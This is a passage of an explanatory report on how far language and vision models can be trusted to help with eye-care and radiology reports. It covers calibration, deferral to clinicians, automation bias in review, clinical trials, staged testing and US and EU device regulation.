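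For example, a model might give 60 reports a confidence of 95% and get 48 of them right (80%), and give another 40 reports a confidence of 70% and get 26 right (65%). The gaps are 15 and 5 points, so the calibration error is:

0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 percentage points

Fluent wording is a poor guide to accuracy because a language model produces true and false sentences in the same way. Its stated confidence is unreliable for a similar reason, because the model generates that number as text too. In *HalluCXR*, Qwen2-VL stated 100% confidence in 89% of its answers, and 73.6% of those answers contained an error. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, models presented 88.4% of their worst errors with high confidence.

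Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. This is a problem for clinics, which most need a warning when a case is hard. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026), the models' confidence in their first diagnosis was nearly constant, at 4.1 to 4.2 out of 5, whether dermatologists had found the case easy or hard.

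The probability that a model assigns to its answer while generating it is often a better measure of whether the answer is correct than the confidence it states. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found this, although every model was still overconfident. *FOCUS* (Restrepo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used such probabilities to test models on retinal photographs. For diabetic retinopathy, the average calibration error was 43.5 points for general models and 19.4 for medical ones. Fine-tuning improved performance on photographs from the collection used for fine-tuning, but its effect on calibration was uneven on other collections.

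Developers can correct overconfidence by comparing a model's confidence scores with its results on labelled cases and adjusting the scores to match. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), simple adjustments of this kind worked better than changing how the model was asked for its confidence.

### Deferral

With deferral, a clinician reviews the reports for which the model's confidence is lowest. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports contain an error, and 60 of these are among the 200 with the lowest confidence. Deferring those 200 leaves 40 errors in 800 reports, which halves the error rate from 10% to 5%. Deferring 200 reports at random would remove only about 20 errors. Clinicians would have to read 140 correct reports along with the 60 that contain errors, and patients benefit only if the clinicians notice those errors.

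Good calibration doesn't guarantee that confidence scores will separate correct reports from errors. A model that gives every report 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't show which reports to defer. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual calibration adjustments don't change how cases rank by confidence, so the same reports still have the lowest scores.

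In a test of eight models on brain scans from patients treated for a tumour, no confidence cut-off for any model brought the error rate among accepted answers to 5% or less. One model's confidence averaged about 97% when it reported an abnormality and about 91% when it did not, whether or not it was right. Deferring its low-confidence answers would therefore have deferred mostly answers that reported no abnormality.

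Most deferral studies in eye care test image classifiers rather than models that write reports. *Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on more than 242,000 retinal photographs. It measured the share of photographs a general image model could classify without help if no more than 5% of the accepted answers were wrong. With the model's ordinary confidence score, the share was 43.7% for glaucoma and 4.7% for macular degeneration. Averaging the model's answers over 20 slightly altered copies of each photograph raised these shares to 60.8% and 57.3%. For diabetic retinopathy, no combination of model and method could classify more than 6.0% of photographs within the 5% error limit. A clinic therefore can't assume that a method that works for one disease will work for another.

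Sulman, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *RetinaGuard*, found a smaller benefit than in the invented example above. Their image model made 229 unsafe decisions on 640 photographs, meaning that it got the screening result wrong or missed a disease. Deferring the 20% of photographs with the lowest confidence caught 68 of these errors, compared with about 46 for random deferral. Their full system, which combined several signs of uncertainty and sometimes consulted a second model, caught 82, leaving 147 unsafe decisions among the 512 accepted photographs. The second model helped much more when the first model was weaker. With the stronger first model, both models were wrong in 160 of the 229 cases.

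A model trained to decide when to defer can also defer the wrong cases. In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) found that one such model mostly deferred photographs of eyes with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. In a screening programme, where few people have glaucoma, such a model could look cautious but leave its errors on healthy eyes uncorrected.

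Estimates of error risk can also be too low for poor images. In the RetinaGuard study, the estimated risk fell from 0.357 for clean photographs to 0.125 for severely blurred ones, even though the model made far more mistakes on the blurred ones. A separate check of sharpness, contrast and similar features before the diagnosis reduced the highest rate of unsafe accepted decisions on degraded photographs from 53.1% to 28.0% of all cases.

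Sharp photographs from a different population are harder to screen out. Sulman and colleagues used labelled cases to set a cut-off that should keep unsafe accepted decisions to 5% of all photographs on average, as long as new cases resemble the old ones. On photographs from the original source, the rate was 5.5%. Because the system accepted only 37.7% of these photographs, about 15% of its accepted decisions were unsafe. On an outside collection, it deferred 87.4% of the photographs, but unsafe accepted decisions still made up 6.8% of all photographs, or more than half of those it accepted. Some of the outside labels were unreliable, which may have exaggerated the failure. Wundram and Baumgartner also tried photographs from a camera not used for their training data, but none of their models classified glaucoma well enough to make deferral worth testing.

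## Does review by a clinician make the output safe?

A clinician who reviews a model's output will catch some of its errors and miss others. In experiments that gave doctors deliberately wrong advice, they often accepted it, sometimes after reaching the right answer on their own. Doctors can also overrule a model's output when it is correct. How well review protects against errors depends on what the clinician sees first, whether the original image is available and how much time there is.

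### Three ways to arrange the review

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, whether it came from a machine or a person. How a clinic arranges the review can reduce or increase both.

| Arrangement | What limits bias | What invites it |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician reads the scan first, then sees the output | The clinician has an answer to compare with the model's | A confident wrong output can talk the clinician out of a right answer |
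| The clinician edits a draft | The clinician can still check every statement | The draft steers attention to what it mentions |
| The clinician checks only flagged cases | There is more time for each case | The missing flag on other cases counts as an all-clear |

For the man who sees door frames as bent, the model's draft might leave out the fluid under his right retina. A doctor who has already seen the fluid will probably notice the omission, but one who starts from the draft would have no reason from it to look for fluid. If the clinic checks only flagged cases and the software doesn't flag this one, no doctor will look at the scan.

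The evidence is mixed on whether it is safer for clinicians to read a case themselves before seeing the model's output. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American doctors written cases from general medicine and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss them. One group saw the model's analysis before answering and scored 85% on average. The other group scored 75% when answering alone, then 82% after seeing the analysis. The difference between 85% and 82% could easily be due to chance.

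In the group that answered first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctors saw the model's analysis and fell in 12 (8%). The doctors' answers also influenced the model's. These doctors pasted their answers into the chat, and in 48% of a sample of cases the model's list, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the doctor's diagnoses. This happened in only 3% of cases when the model went first. A clinic that wants an independent second opinion should therefore get the model's answer before entering the doctor's.

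AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a more direct test by Pesapane and colleagues. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with software that suggested a category of cancer risk. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the suggestions by one category. When the radiologists saw a wrong suggestion before reading the mammogram, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36%). When they read the mammogram first, they changed their own answer to match the wrong suggestion in 61 of 180 (34%). An independent first reading helped little in this test because the radiologists could still change their answers.

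A clinic can also keep the two readings apart to the end. Camacho-García-Formentí, Baylón-Vázquez and colleagues (2025), in *Synergistic AI-resident approach achieves superior diagnostic accuracy in tertiary ophthalmic care*, compared first-year trainees at a Mexican eye hospital with software that measures the optic nerve head in photographs. They counted a patient as a glaucoma suspect if either the trainee or the software did. Their percentages correspond to these counts for 245 patients:

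| Reader | Suspects found (of 46) | False alarms (of 199) |
|---|---|---|
| Trainee | 23 | 19 |
| Software | 29 | 11 |
| Either one | 37 | 27 |

The trainee and the software could not influence each other's readings, so this rule avoids automation bias. It found 14 more suspects than the trainees alone but also raised eight more false alarms. The comparison included only the 245 patients for whom the trainee, the software and three experts had all produced a measurement, and the software rejected the photographs of 38% of all patients.

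### The EyeFM trial

The best evidence that a model can help eye doctors comes from a randomised trial of EyeFM, a vision-language model trained on 14.5 million eye images and the accompanying clinical text (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2025). *The rise of multimodal foundation models in medicine and ophthalmology* (Ashraf, Adams and colleagues, 2026), a commentary from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, describes the trial's design and results. The trial enrolled 668 participants at high risk of retinal disease at one screening centre in China. It randomly assigned eight ophthalmologists to work with EyeFM and eight to work without it. A panel of experts supplied the reference standard.

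| Outcome | With EyeFM | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 92.2% | 75.4% |
| Score for standardised reporting | 37 | 33 |
| Patients who followed advice on self-management | 70.1% | 49.1% |
| Patients who followed advice to see a specialist | 33.7% | 20.2% |

Wrong diagnoses fell by about two-thirds, from 24.6% to 7.8%. With only eight doctors in each group, some of that drop could reflect a difference in skill between the groups. If each doctor saw about 42 patients and results from the same doctor had a correlation (*ρ*) of 0.05, the design effect would be about 3, and the trial would be about as informative as one with 220 independent patients. The confidence interval for the 16.8-percentage-point difference would then be roughly 7 to 26 points, which is wide but still clearly favours EyeFM.

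Ashraf and colleagues point out that the trial can't show whether the benefit would carry over to other centres and populations. It mainly covered common retinal diseases, so it offers little evidence on rare ones, and it did not follow patients long enough to find out whether they kept more of their sight. A later analysis found that EyeFM was better at detecting abnormalities, while the ophthalmologists were better at confirming that an eye was normal, so the benefit could be smaller in settings where most eyes are healthy than it was in the trial.

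The trial also does not show how well the doctors reviewed EyeFM's output. If the model alone would have been right in 92% of cases, doctors who copied it every time would also have scored 92%. To distinguish good review from blind acceptance, researchers need to know how often doctors corrected the model when it was wrong, and the commentary does not give that figure.

EyeFM's success does not show that a small text-only model like Ophtha-LLaMA2 is safe, because EyeFM works from images and its users could compare its answer with the same images. The closest eye study of text-only support is much smaller. In *Improve the efficiency and accuracy of ophthalmologists' clinical decision-making*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested an older kind of program that picks out key terms from a patient's record and suggests a diagnosis. Three junior doctors were right in 78 of 90 readings without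 the program and 86 with it, while three senior doctors improved from 84 to 87. The doctors could name up to three diagnoses, all the patients had one of five common diseases, and the researchers did not deliberately include any wrong suggestions.

A study of brain scans tested a task closer to drafting an impression. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, radiologists made 500 diagnoses with and without help from DeepSeek-R1, a language model that suggested a diagnosis from the written findings. Accuracy rose from 77% without help to 93% with it. With help, 104 wrong diagnoses became right, but 24 right ones became wrong, about one in 16 of those the radiologists had got right by themselves.

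### What happens when the advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the clearest test with a language model, a 2025 trial in Pakistan. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each worked through six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the suggestions for three cases.

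Doctors given sound suggestions named the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given flawed ones. The flawed suggestions contained errors in three of the six cases. If they did not lower accuracy in the other three, the drop in the cases with errors was about twice as large, or 29 percentage points. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read a wrong suggestion was probably larger.

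A clinician's experience helps, but not enough to make the output safe. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
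|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures are too pessimistic to apply directly to a clinic. The suggestions were simulated and wrong far more often than a useful product's would be, and the radiologists did not rate the same mammograms unaided. A 2026 study in the journal *Radiology* used 60 mammograms and did include unaided readings. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the software had missed a cancer in 14 of the mammograms and raised a false alarm in another 14. For the missed cancers, the radiologists' median sensitivity was 71% alone and 39% with the software, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed that they also searched these images slightly less.

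In cases where the software raised false alarms, however, the radiologists' specificity was higher with the software (39%) than without it (21%). They seem to have been able to inspect a mark and dismiss it, but had no mark to inspect when the software missed something. Reviewers of drafted eye reports probably have the same difficulty with omissions, because the doctor can check a false "fluid under the retina" at a particular place on the scan, but a missing haemorrhage gives no location to check.

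Wrong output can also affect the treatment without affecting the diagnosis. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested how wrong estimates of cancer risk affected trainees in breast imaging. The trainees changed the patient's management to follow the estimate in 19.4% of the cases they had put in the right category. In an eye clinic, a doctor might recognise active wet macular degeneration and still postpone the injection because the model rated the case as low risk. A study that scores only the diagnosis would mark that case as correct.

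Some results are more reassuring. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first reading when it came from a machine rather than a colleague. But overall accuracy was lower with the machine (80.8% against 85.0%) because it raised more false alarms. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in real clinics, where doctors who received a chatbot's assessment wrote notes that looked no different from other doctors' notes. This is evidence that they didn't copy the assessments wholesale, but it doesn't show how they handled the occasional wrong one.

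### Editing drafts

There is less evidence about drafted reports than about diagnostic suggestions. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) tested simulated AI drafts with a radiologist and two trainees, who reported on 20 chest CT scans starting from either a draft or a standard template for a normal scan. Half of the drafts contained one to three planted errors. The drafts cut the median reporting time from 573 to 435 seconds, and signed reports started from a draft averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors, compared with 0.38 for those started from the template.

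Acosta and colleagues take this as a sign that drafts save time without reducing accuracy. But with about 30 reports in each group, a rough interval for the difference runs from 0.45 fewer errors per report to 0.23 more, so the drafts could have made the reports considerably worse. The researchers did not report what share of the planted errors remained after review. Four of the researchers, including the senior author, worked part-time for a company that develops radiology software.

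*For the record*, a review of software that writes up consultations, cites a study of notes from speech recognition in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The paper also notes that omissions are especially hard to spot, and that clinicians in one simulation needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

Researchers at Dartmouth found that doctors could need longer to edit an AI-drafted reply to a patient's message than to write one from scratch, the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health reports. The drafts often added errors and left out questions that the doctor should have asked. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health workers in New York used AI drafts only 19.4% of the time. These figures measure effort and uptake, not how many errors reached patients.

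### When doctors overrule correct advice

Doctors can also trust software too little. Medical Economics cites evidence that people tend to override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate, and that highly trained experts do so most. A retinopathy screening programme in Navarre, Spain, provides an example.

Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues (2025), in *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence*, studied a hospital's screening programme before and after it introduced NaIA-RD, an image classifier they had developed for the hospital. Four GPs look at photographs of the retina and decide which patients' images to send to an ophthalmologist. Since July 2020, they have seen the software's proposal first. They accepted at least 94.6% of its proposals not to refer a patient, but only 23.4% to 86.6% of its proposals to refer, depending on the GP.

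An ophthalmologist then did a blind grading of 328 cases in which a GP had overruled a referral proposed by the software. The ophthalmologist agreed with the software's proposal in 306 of them (93%).

That percentage doesn't apply to every overruled referral. The researchers chose cases from 2020 and 2021 in which the GP had recorded mild retinopathy, because these were the most difficult and informative. These cases make up about a tenth of the roughly 3,000 referrals that GPs overruled by the end of 2023. Many of the others probably involved poor photographs, for which the software always proposes referral, and GPs may have had good reason to accept some of those photographs. A single ophthalmologist's judgement is also an imperfect standard.

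The GPs' results suggest that overruling the referral proposals mattered. Among patients screened by the GP who followed the most proposals, 13.3% were referred and given an appointment for a full eye examination, compared with 3.8% for the GP who followed the fewest. Both GPs screened random patients from the same population, so the second probably missed many people who needed an examination.

Pinto and colleagues suggest that the software could do the first reading alone, with ophthalmologists checking only the cases it flags. This would have cut the number of readings from about 26,300 to about 6,200. They report that the GPs never found sight-threatening retinopathy in a patient the software had cleared. But the GPs referred only 180 of about 16,800 cleared patients, and no ophthalmologist looked at the rest. In a separate test on 122 patients, the GPs' own decisions identified only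 43% of those who needed a referral, so the GPs were not a reliable check on what the software missed. A clinic that reviews only flagged cases also needs to send a random sample of the unflagged ones to a specialist.

### The errors that remain

The rate of serious errors after review is the rate in the drafts multiplied by the share that reviewers miss. If 6% of drafts contain a serious error, as the raters found for incorrect content in the FFA-GPT study, and reviewers miss 30% of them, the result is:

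0.06 × 0.30 = 0.018, or 1.8% of signed reports

| Share of serious errors missed | Reports that still contain one | Number in 10,000 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 60 |
| 30% | 1.8% | 180 |
| 60% | 3.6% | 360 |

Whether a serious error rate of 1.8% after review is acceptable depends on how often doctors make serious errors without the model. If they make them in 3% of reports, using the model with a reviewer prevents 120 serious errors per 10,000 reports. If they make them in only 1%, it adds 80. To match that 1% rate, reviewers could miss no more than a sixth of the serious errors in the drafts.

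Reviewers can also introduce errors, as the GPs in Navarre did. If they do so in 0.5% of the 94% of drafts that were correct, the final error rate rises from 1.8% to about 2.3%.

The unaided rate is hard to find. *RadCLARE* cites an everyday error rate of 3–5% for radiology reports, but that includes slips such as spelling mistakes. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists found faulty sentences in 11.0% of their colleagues' reports and 12.3% of the model's. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes another large X-ray study, in which readers found missed abnormalities in 17.8% of radiologists' reports and 18.5% of AI reports. Comparing 1.8% with any of these figures would be misleading because they count different things. A clinic has to measure its own doctors' serious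 errors by the same definition it uses for the model. It should also consider how much safer the doctors' reports would be if a colleague reviewed them too.

### How to improve the review

One remedy is to show the source text beside each claim. If the impression reads "active wet macular degeneration OD", the reviewer can see whether the findings mention fluid and in which eye. This should help reviewers catch fabrications and laterality errors. An omitted finding has no claim to appear beside, so the software should also highlight every finding the impression does not use.

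For images, the nearest equivalent is a heatmap, which marks the areas that influenced the model most. Pesapane's radiologists followed wrong suggestions 18% of the time with heatmaps, compared with 36% when they saw the suggestion first. However, they used heatmaps in the last of three rounds with the same 200 mammograms, so practice may explain part of the improvement. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an earlier study in which doctors with biased AI advice were right 61.7% of the time without explanations and 63.9% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Explanations can also increase trust in a wrong answer, so a clinic should test them on cases where the model is wrong.

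An independent first reading works better if it leaves a record. The software could hide its output until the doctor has saved a diagnosis, then send the case to another person if the output and the diagnosis differ. Telling doctors to answer first may not be enough, since 6 of the 43 doctors whom Everett and colleagues asked to do so did not fully follow the procedure. Requiring an independent first reading also loses much of the time the software saves, so a clinic might reserve it for the decisions with the most at stake, such as whether to start or stop injections.

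A clinic could estimate how many errors reviewers miss by inserting known mistakes into copies of old reports, mixing these with the day's drafts and counting how many the reviewers correct. If they miss 15 of 50, the estimated miss rate is 30%, with a confidence interval of 19% to 44%. If 6% of drafts had serious errors, that interval implies that between 1.1% and 2.6% would still have them after review. The planted errors should include omissions and mix-ups between the left and right eye, and the software must keep the test reports out of patients' records. Planted errors should also be fairly rare, because reviewers who find a mistake in every third draft may become more watchful than in ordinary work.

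Review doesn't help if the clinician has no time to look or takes less than a second, as in the quickest correction in Freiburg. Suppose a clinic expects drafts to save two minutes on each of 60 reports a day and books more patients into those two hours. If careful review then takes 90 seconds longer per report than planned, the doctor is an hour and a half behind by evening, and skimming is the easiest way to catch up. It is safer to measure how long careful review takes before changing the schedule.

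### When the reviewer can't see the image

A clinician reviewing a text-only model's draft may have only the written findings and no way to tell whether they are true. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. A reviewer without the scan may therefore also be less inclined to look for errors.

Suppose a man sees straight door frames as bent, and a junior doctor overlooks the fluid in his right eye and writes "no fluid OD". The model drafts "inactive macular degeneration, review in six months". A senior doctor reads both sentences, sees that they agree and signs the report. The man goes without treatment and loses central vision in that eye.

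Blaming only the person who signed would be unfair. The junior doctor is responsible for the findings, and the senior doctor for drawing the impression from them. The hospital is responsible for a procedure in which nobody compared the final report with the scan. The law varies between countries, and a court may treat a signature as approval of the whole report, even if the doctor could not check all of it.

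Hospitals can avoid much of this uncertainty by putting the scan one click away from the draft and giving reviewers time to open it. If that isn't possible, the report should name the person who read the scan and state that the reviewer checked only the text. The doctor deciding on treatment then knows that the reviewer did not check the scan, and can look at it before postponing an injection.

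## What testing and rules should precede and follow clinical use?

A hospital should test a model in stages, starting with past cases, where a mistake can't hurt anyone. Most published studies stop after the first stage or two. Legal requirements also apply, and they depend mainly on what the developer intends the software to do. Both the testing and the legal requirements continue after the model enters clinical use.

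### Six stages of evidence

| Stage | Question | Main measures | Result that should stop progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Does the model work on old cases like those it was trained on? | Serious errors, sensitivity, specificity | It misses more urgent disease than the limit allows, or a simpler method does as well |
| External validation | Does it work on another hospital's cases? | The same, for each device and patient group | Any important group falls below the limit |
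| Silent trial | Does it work on live cases? | Share of cases processed, disagreements with doctors | Files go missing, or results are clearly worse than on old cases |
| Supervised pilot | Can doctors use it safely? | Errors left after review, time per report, share of cases in which staff use it | Reviewers miss too many errors, or careful review takes longer than the clinic can afford |
| Controlled trial | Do patients do better with it than without it? | Missed disease, time to treatment, vision | More missed disease, or no benefit that justifies the cost |
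| Monitoring | Does it stay safe? | Audited errors, corrections, incidents | Errors rise above the limit |

Testing in this order limits how many patients an untested model can harm. The first three stages put almost nobody at risk, so a hospital has little excuse for skipping them. For a model bought from outside, the local test described earlier serves as the external validation.

In a silent trial, the model runs on each day's cases, but the doctors treating the patients don't see its output. This exposes problems that tests on archived cases miss, because researchers have usually removed duplicates and unreadable scans from the archive. In a working clinic, a scan may arrive twice, without the file for the other eye, or an hour after the patient has gone home. If many new reports never reach the model, it will be much less useful than its accuracy on old reports suggests.

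Because the signed report may be wrong, a specialist who isn't treating the patient should examine the cases where the doctor and the model disagree, along with a random sample of those where they agree. The hospital also needs a rule for when to disclose the model's findings during the study. If the model's output includes a retinal detachment that is missing from the doctor's report, somebody has to look at the scan that day, without waiting for the study to end.

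The supervised pilot is the first stage in which the output can affect treatment. It should involve a few doctors, with a second specialist checking every report they sign. One serious error doesn't have to end the pilot, because doctors make serious errors too, but the hospital should pause until it knows the cause. If the model mixed up the left and right eyes because one scanner lists the left eye first, it will probably make the same error on later scans from that scanner.

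Controlled trials often randomly assign whole clinics or doctors instead of individual patients. A doctor who sees drafts for half her patients may start to assess the other half differently, which would make the comparison less reliable. *AI From hype to real world clinical value* (2026) cites such a trial, in which software that works without a doctor increased the productivity of specialist clinics. Higher productivity helps a clinic with a long waiting list, but it doesn't mean that patients kept more of their sight. The EyeFM trial came closer to measuring patient benefit by recording correct diagnoses and whether patients followed advice.

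### Matching the tests to the task

Wang and colleagues recommend more checking and human oversight as the consequences of an error grow. Applied to the four tasks, that principle might lead to requirements like these:

| Task | Needed before routine use | When to add a controlled trial |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Retrospective test on every report layout, local test, short silent trial and pilot | Rarely, if staff can compare each value with the printout |
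| Classification | Tests with enough urgent and rare cases, silent trial, pilot | If the category decides how long a patient waits |
| Drafting the impression | All stages through the pilot, with the scan available to reviewers | If the clinic plans to shorten or reduce the doctor's review |
| Writing the report from an image | All stages through the pilot, on every type of scanner | Before wide use |

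All four tasks need monitoring, but the safeguards should also depend on how the output is used. Extracting the length of the eye for a research database is fairly harmless, but surgeons use the same number to choose the power of an artificial lens. An error of one millimetre can leave the patient out of focus by about 2.5 to 3 dioptres, enough to need fairly strong glasses. Every value extracted for this purpose needs an independent check before surgery.

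Even when a model only copies numbers, its accuracy can depend on details that a later user might change. Wang and colleagues describe a test on 40 reports of eye measurements in which ChatGPT was more accurate when the researchers specified the region of interest. The hospital should therefore settle the prompt and file preparation before the final test, and repeat the test if it changes either.

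A language model also shouldn't do a calculation that an ordinary program can do exactly. In another study cited by Wang and colleagues, ChatGPT's attempts to reproduce a standard lens power formula in 180 eyes differed from the formula's results by 0.30 dioptres on average, and about a fifth were off by more than half a dioptre. A conventional calculator would make no such errors if it received the right measurements. Separating the extraction of measurements from the calculation also makes testing easier, because the hospital can check each independently.

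### How far eye studies have got

*Artificial Intelligence in Eye Disease* (Alharbi, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 270 original studies of AI in eye care published up to 10 August 2026. Most of the studies tested image classifiers, so the review's findings apply more to screening software than to drafted reports.

| Feature | Studies out of 270 |
|---|---|
| Any external validation | 130 (48%) |
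| External validation with a clinical, geographic, prospective or real-world component | 95 (35%) |
| Direct comparison with clinicians, a conventional method or usual care | 49 (18%) |
| Measured efficiency, workflow or implementation | 26 (10%) |
| Quasi-experimental or implementation design | 5 (2%) |
| Randomised or other interventional design | 4 (1.5%) |
| Measured safety or potential harm | 2 (0.7%) |

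At most four of the 270 studies were therefore randomised. Alharbi and colleagues don't count prospective studies separately. The figure of 95 also includes tests on old cases from another hospital, so it can't be used as the number of prospective studies.

Only 13 studies evaluated general language or vision-language models such as ChatGPT, and six of those included a direct clinical comparison. The research shows signs of improvement, since 11 of the 26 workflow studies date from 2026, even though the review covered only part of that year. But only two of the 270 studies measured harm, so the lack of reported harm is almost no evidence of safety.

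One study in the review is also a good reason to test the exact product a hospital plans to use. It compared six platforms that build image classifiers automatically. On patients from outside the training data, Google's Vertex AI had an AUC of 0.380 for detecting diabetic retinopathy that needed a referral, which is worse than guessing. Other platforms scored 0.93 to 0.94. Alharbi and colleagues confirmed the low figure against the original study.

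### Why staff at the Beijing clinic stopped using the AI

A model can pass its accuracy tests and still go unused. In September 2026, Yan and colleagues described in *Nature Medicine* a system in clinical use at the AI-Agent Augmented Tsinghua Eye Clinic (AI-TEC) in Beijing. Parker (2026) reports in *Chinese Clinic Uses AI on Real Ophthalmology Patients* that the clinic began using the system in November 2025. Its five types of AI agent collect the patient's history, set priorities and schedule tests, support diagnosis, help with decisions and follow patients up. Ophthalmologists remain involved throughout.

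Nield (2026), in *China Just Let AI Run an Eye Clinic. Here's What Happened*, reports that the image model did poorly at first, but its AUC rose above 0.93 after ophthalmologists supplied 1,426 clear, correctly labelled images. These helped more than the original training set of almost 27,000 images, which were of lower quality and less fully labelled.

Staff used the system often at first, then much less. Five months after the launch, they used it in 41 of that month's 1,113 examinations (3.7%). The researchers then made it faster, with fewer clicks and less typing, and the next month staff used it in 259 of 1,126 examinations (23.0%).

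Accuracy alone didn't get the doctors to use the system. They also had to find it worth their time. If a tool adds 40 seconds of clicking and typing per examination, using it for all 1,113 examinations would take more than 12 hours of staff time a month. The system's output also didn't always answer the doctor's question. Nield notes that the AI checks whether a disease is present, while a doctor starts with a symptom such as blurred vision. If the system correctly reports no macular degeneration, the doctor still has to find the cause of the symptom.

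Parker points out that the simpler design may not have caused the whole increase. There was no comparison clinic, and the researchers may have encouraged staff to try the new version. Use had already fallen once after a strong start, so one better month doesn't show that the improvement lasted. Even in that month, staff did not use the system in 77% of examinations, and the figures don't show whether patients benefited in the other 23%.

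Low use also makes safety hard to judge. If a system makes a serious error in 1% of cases, there is a 66% chance of seeing none in 41 uses. With 259 uses, the chance falls to about 7%. Doctors may also choose easy cases for the system, or turn to it only when they are stuck, and either habit would skew the observed error rate. A pilot should therefore record which cases staff leave out and why.

Uptake has been slow in the United States as well as in Beijing. *AI From hype to real world clinical value* notes that use of AI to detect diabetic retinopathy there has grown since 2021 but remains low compared with the number of eligible patients, despite regulatory authorisation and positive trials.

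### When the software is a medical device

Whether a language model counts as a medical device depends largely on its intended use. A general chatbot that helps people write letters isn't a medical device, but the same model may become one when a company sells it to diagnose glaucoma. A hospital that fine-tunes a general model for diagnosis gives it a medical purpose that the original developer may never have claimed, and can take on some of a manufacturer's duties. Countries differ on how much a doctor's ability to check the model's advice affects whether it counts as a device.

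#### United States

In 2016, the US Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets this exclusion in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version, issued on 29 January, replaced one from 6 January. The guidance isn't binding, but developers who ignore it take a considerable risk.

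To qualify, software has to meet four criteria. Two law firms set them out in Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support CDS Software Guidance* (2026). In simplified form, the software must:

- not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or certain signals and patterns from medical equipment
- display, analyse or print medical information
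- support a health professional's decisions on prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or make recommendations about them
- let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software

A model that interprets an OCT scan doesn't meet the first criterion, so it is a device even if a doctor checks every report. A text-only model that drafts an impression is more likely to avoid being classed as a device. The consultancy Hardian Health notes in *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* that FDA now more explicitly allows software to give a single recommendation, which favors a model that writes one diagnosis.

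The fourth criterion may be harder to meet. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, FDA recommends that developers state the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. A developer who fine-tunes another company's model may know little about how that company trained it. According to the National Law Review, FDA also considers the level of automation and whether the decision is urgent. A tool that drafts routine glaucoma letters therefore has a stronger case for meeting the criterion than one that decides who needs urgent surgery.

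Being able to review the basis for a recommendation is also a limited safeguard. A doctor may be able to see that "inactive macular degeneration" follows from "no fluid", but this doesn't help if the person who wrote the findings overlooked the fluid. If software falls outside the definition of a device, FDA doesn't review it before sale, so the hospital itself has to ask the developer for the evidence.

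#### European Union

EU device law covers software that its manufacturer intends for diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. Unlike US law, it has no exemption based on a doctor's ability to check the output. Software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions generally falls into class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could cause, and an outside body must assess it before sale. Software that only stores or transmits results usually isn't a device. A hospital can make a device for its own use under lighter rules, but it must justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs, and it can't transfer the device to another institution.

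The AI Act adds separate duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality, record keeping and human oversight. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that AI medical devices fall under these rules. This usually applies when the device needs an outside assessment, as most diagnostic software does.

These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. The dates that matter most to eye clinics are:

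| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Duty to support staff's understanding of AI, in a milder form since July 2026 |
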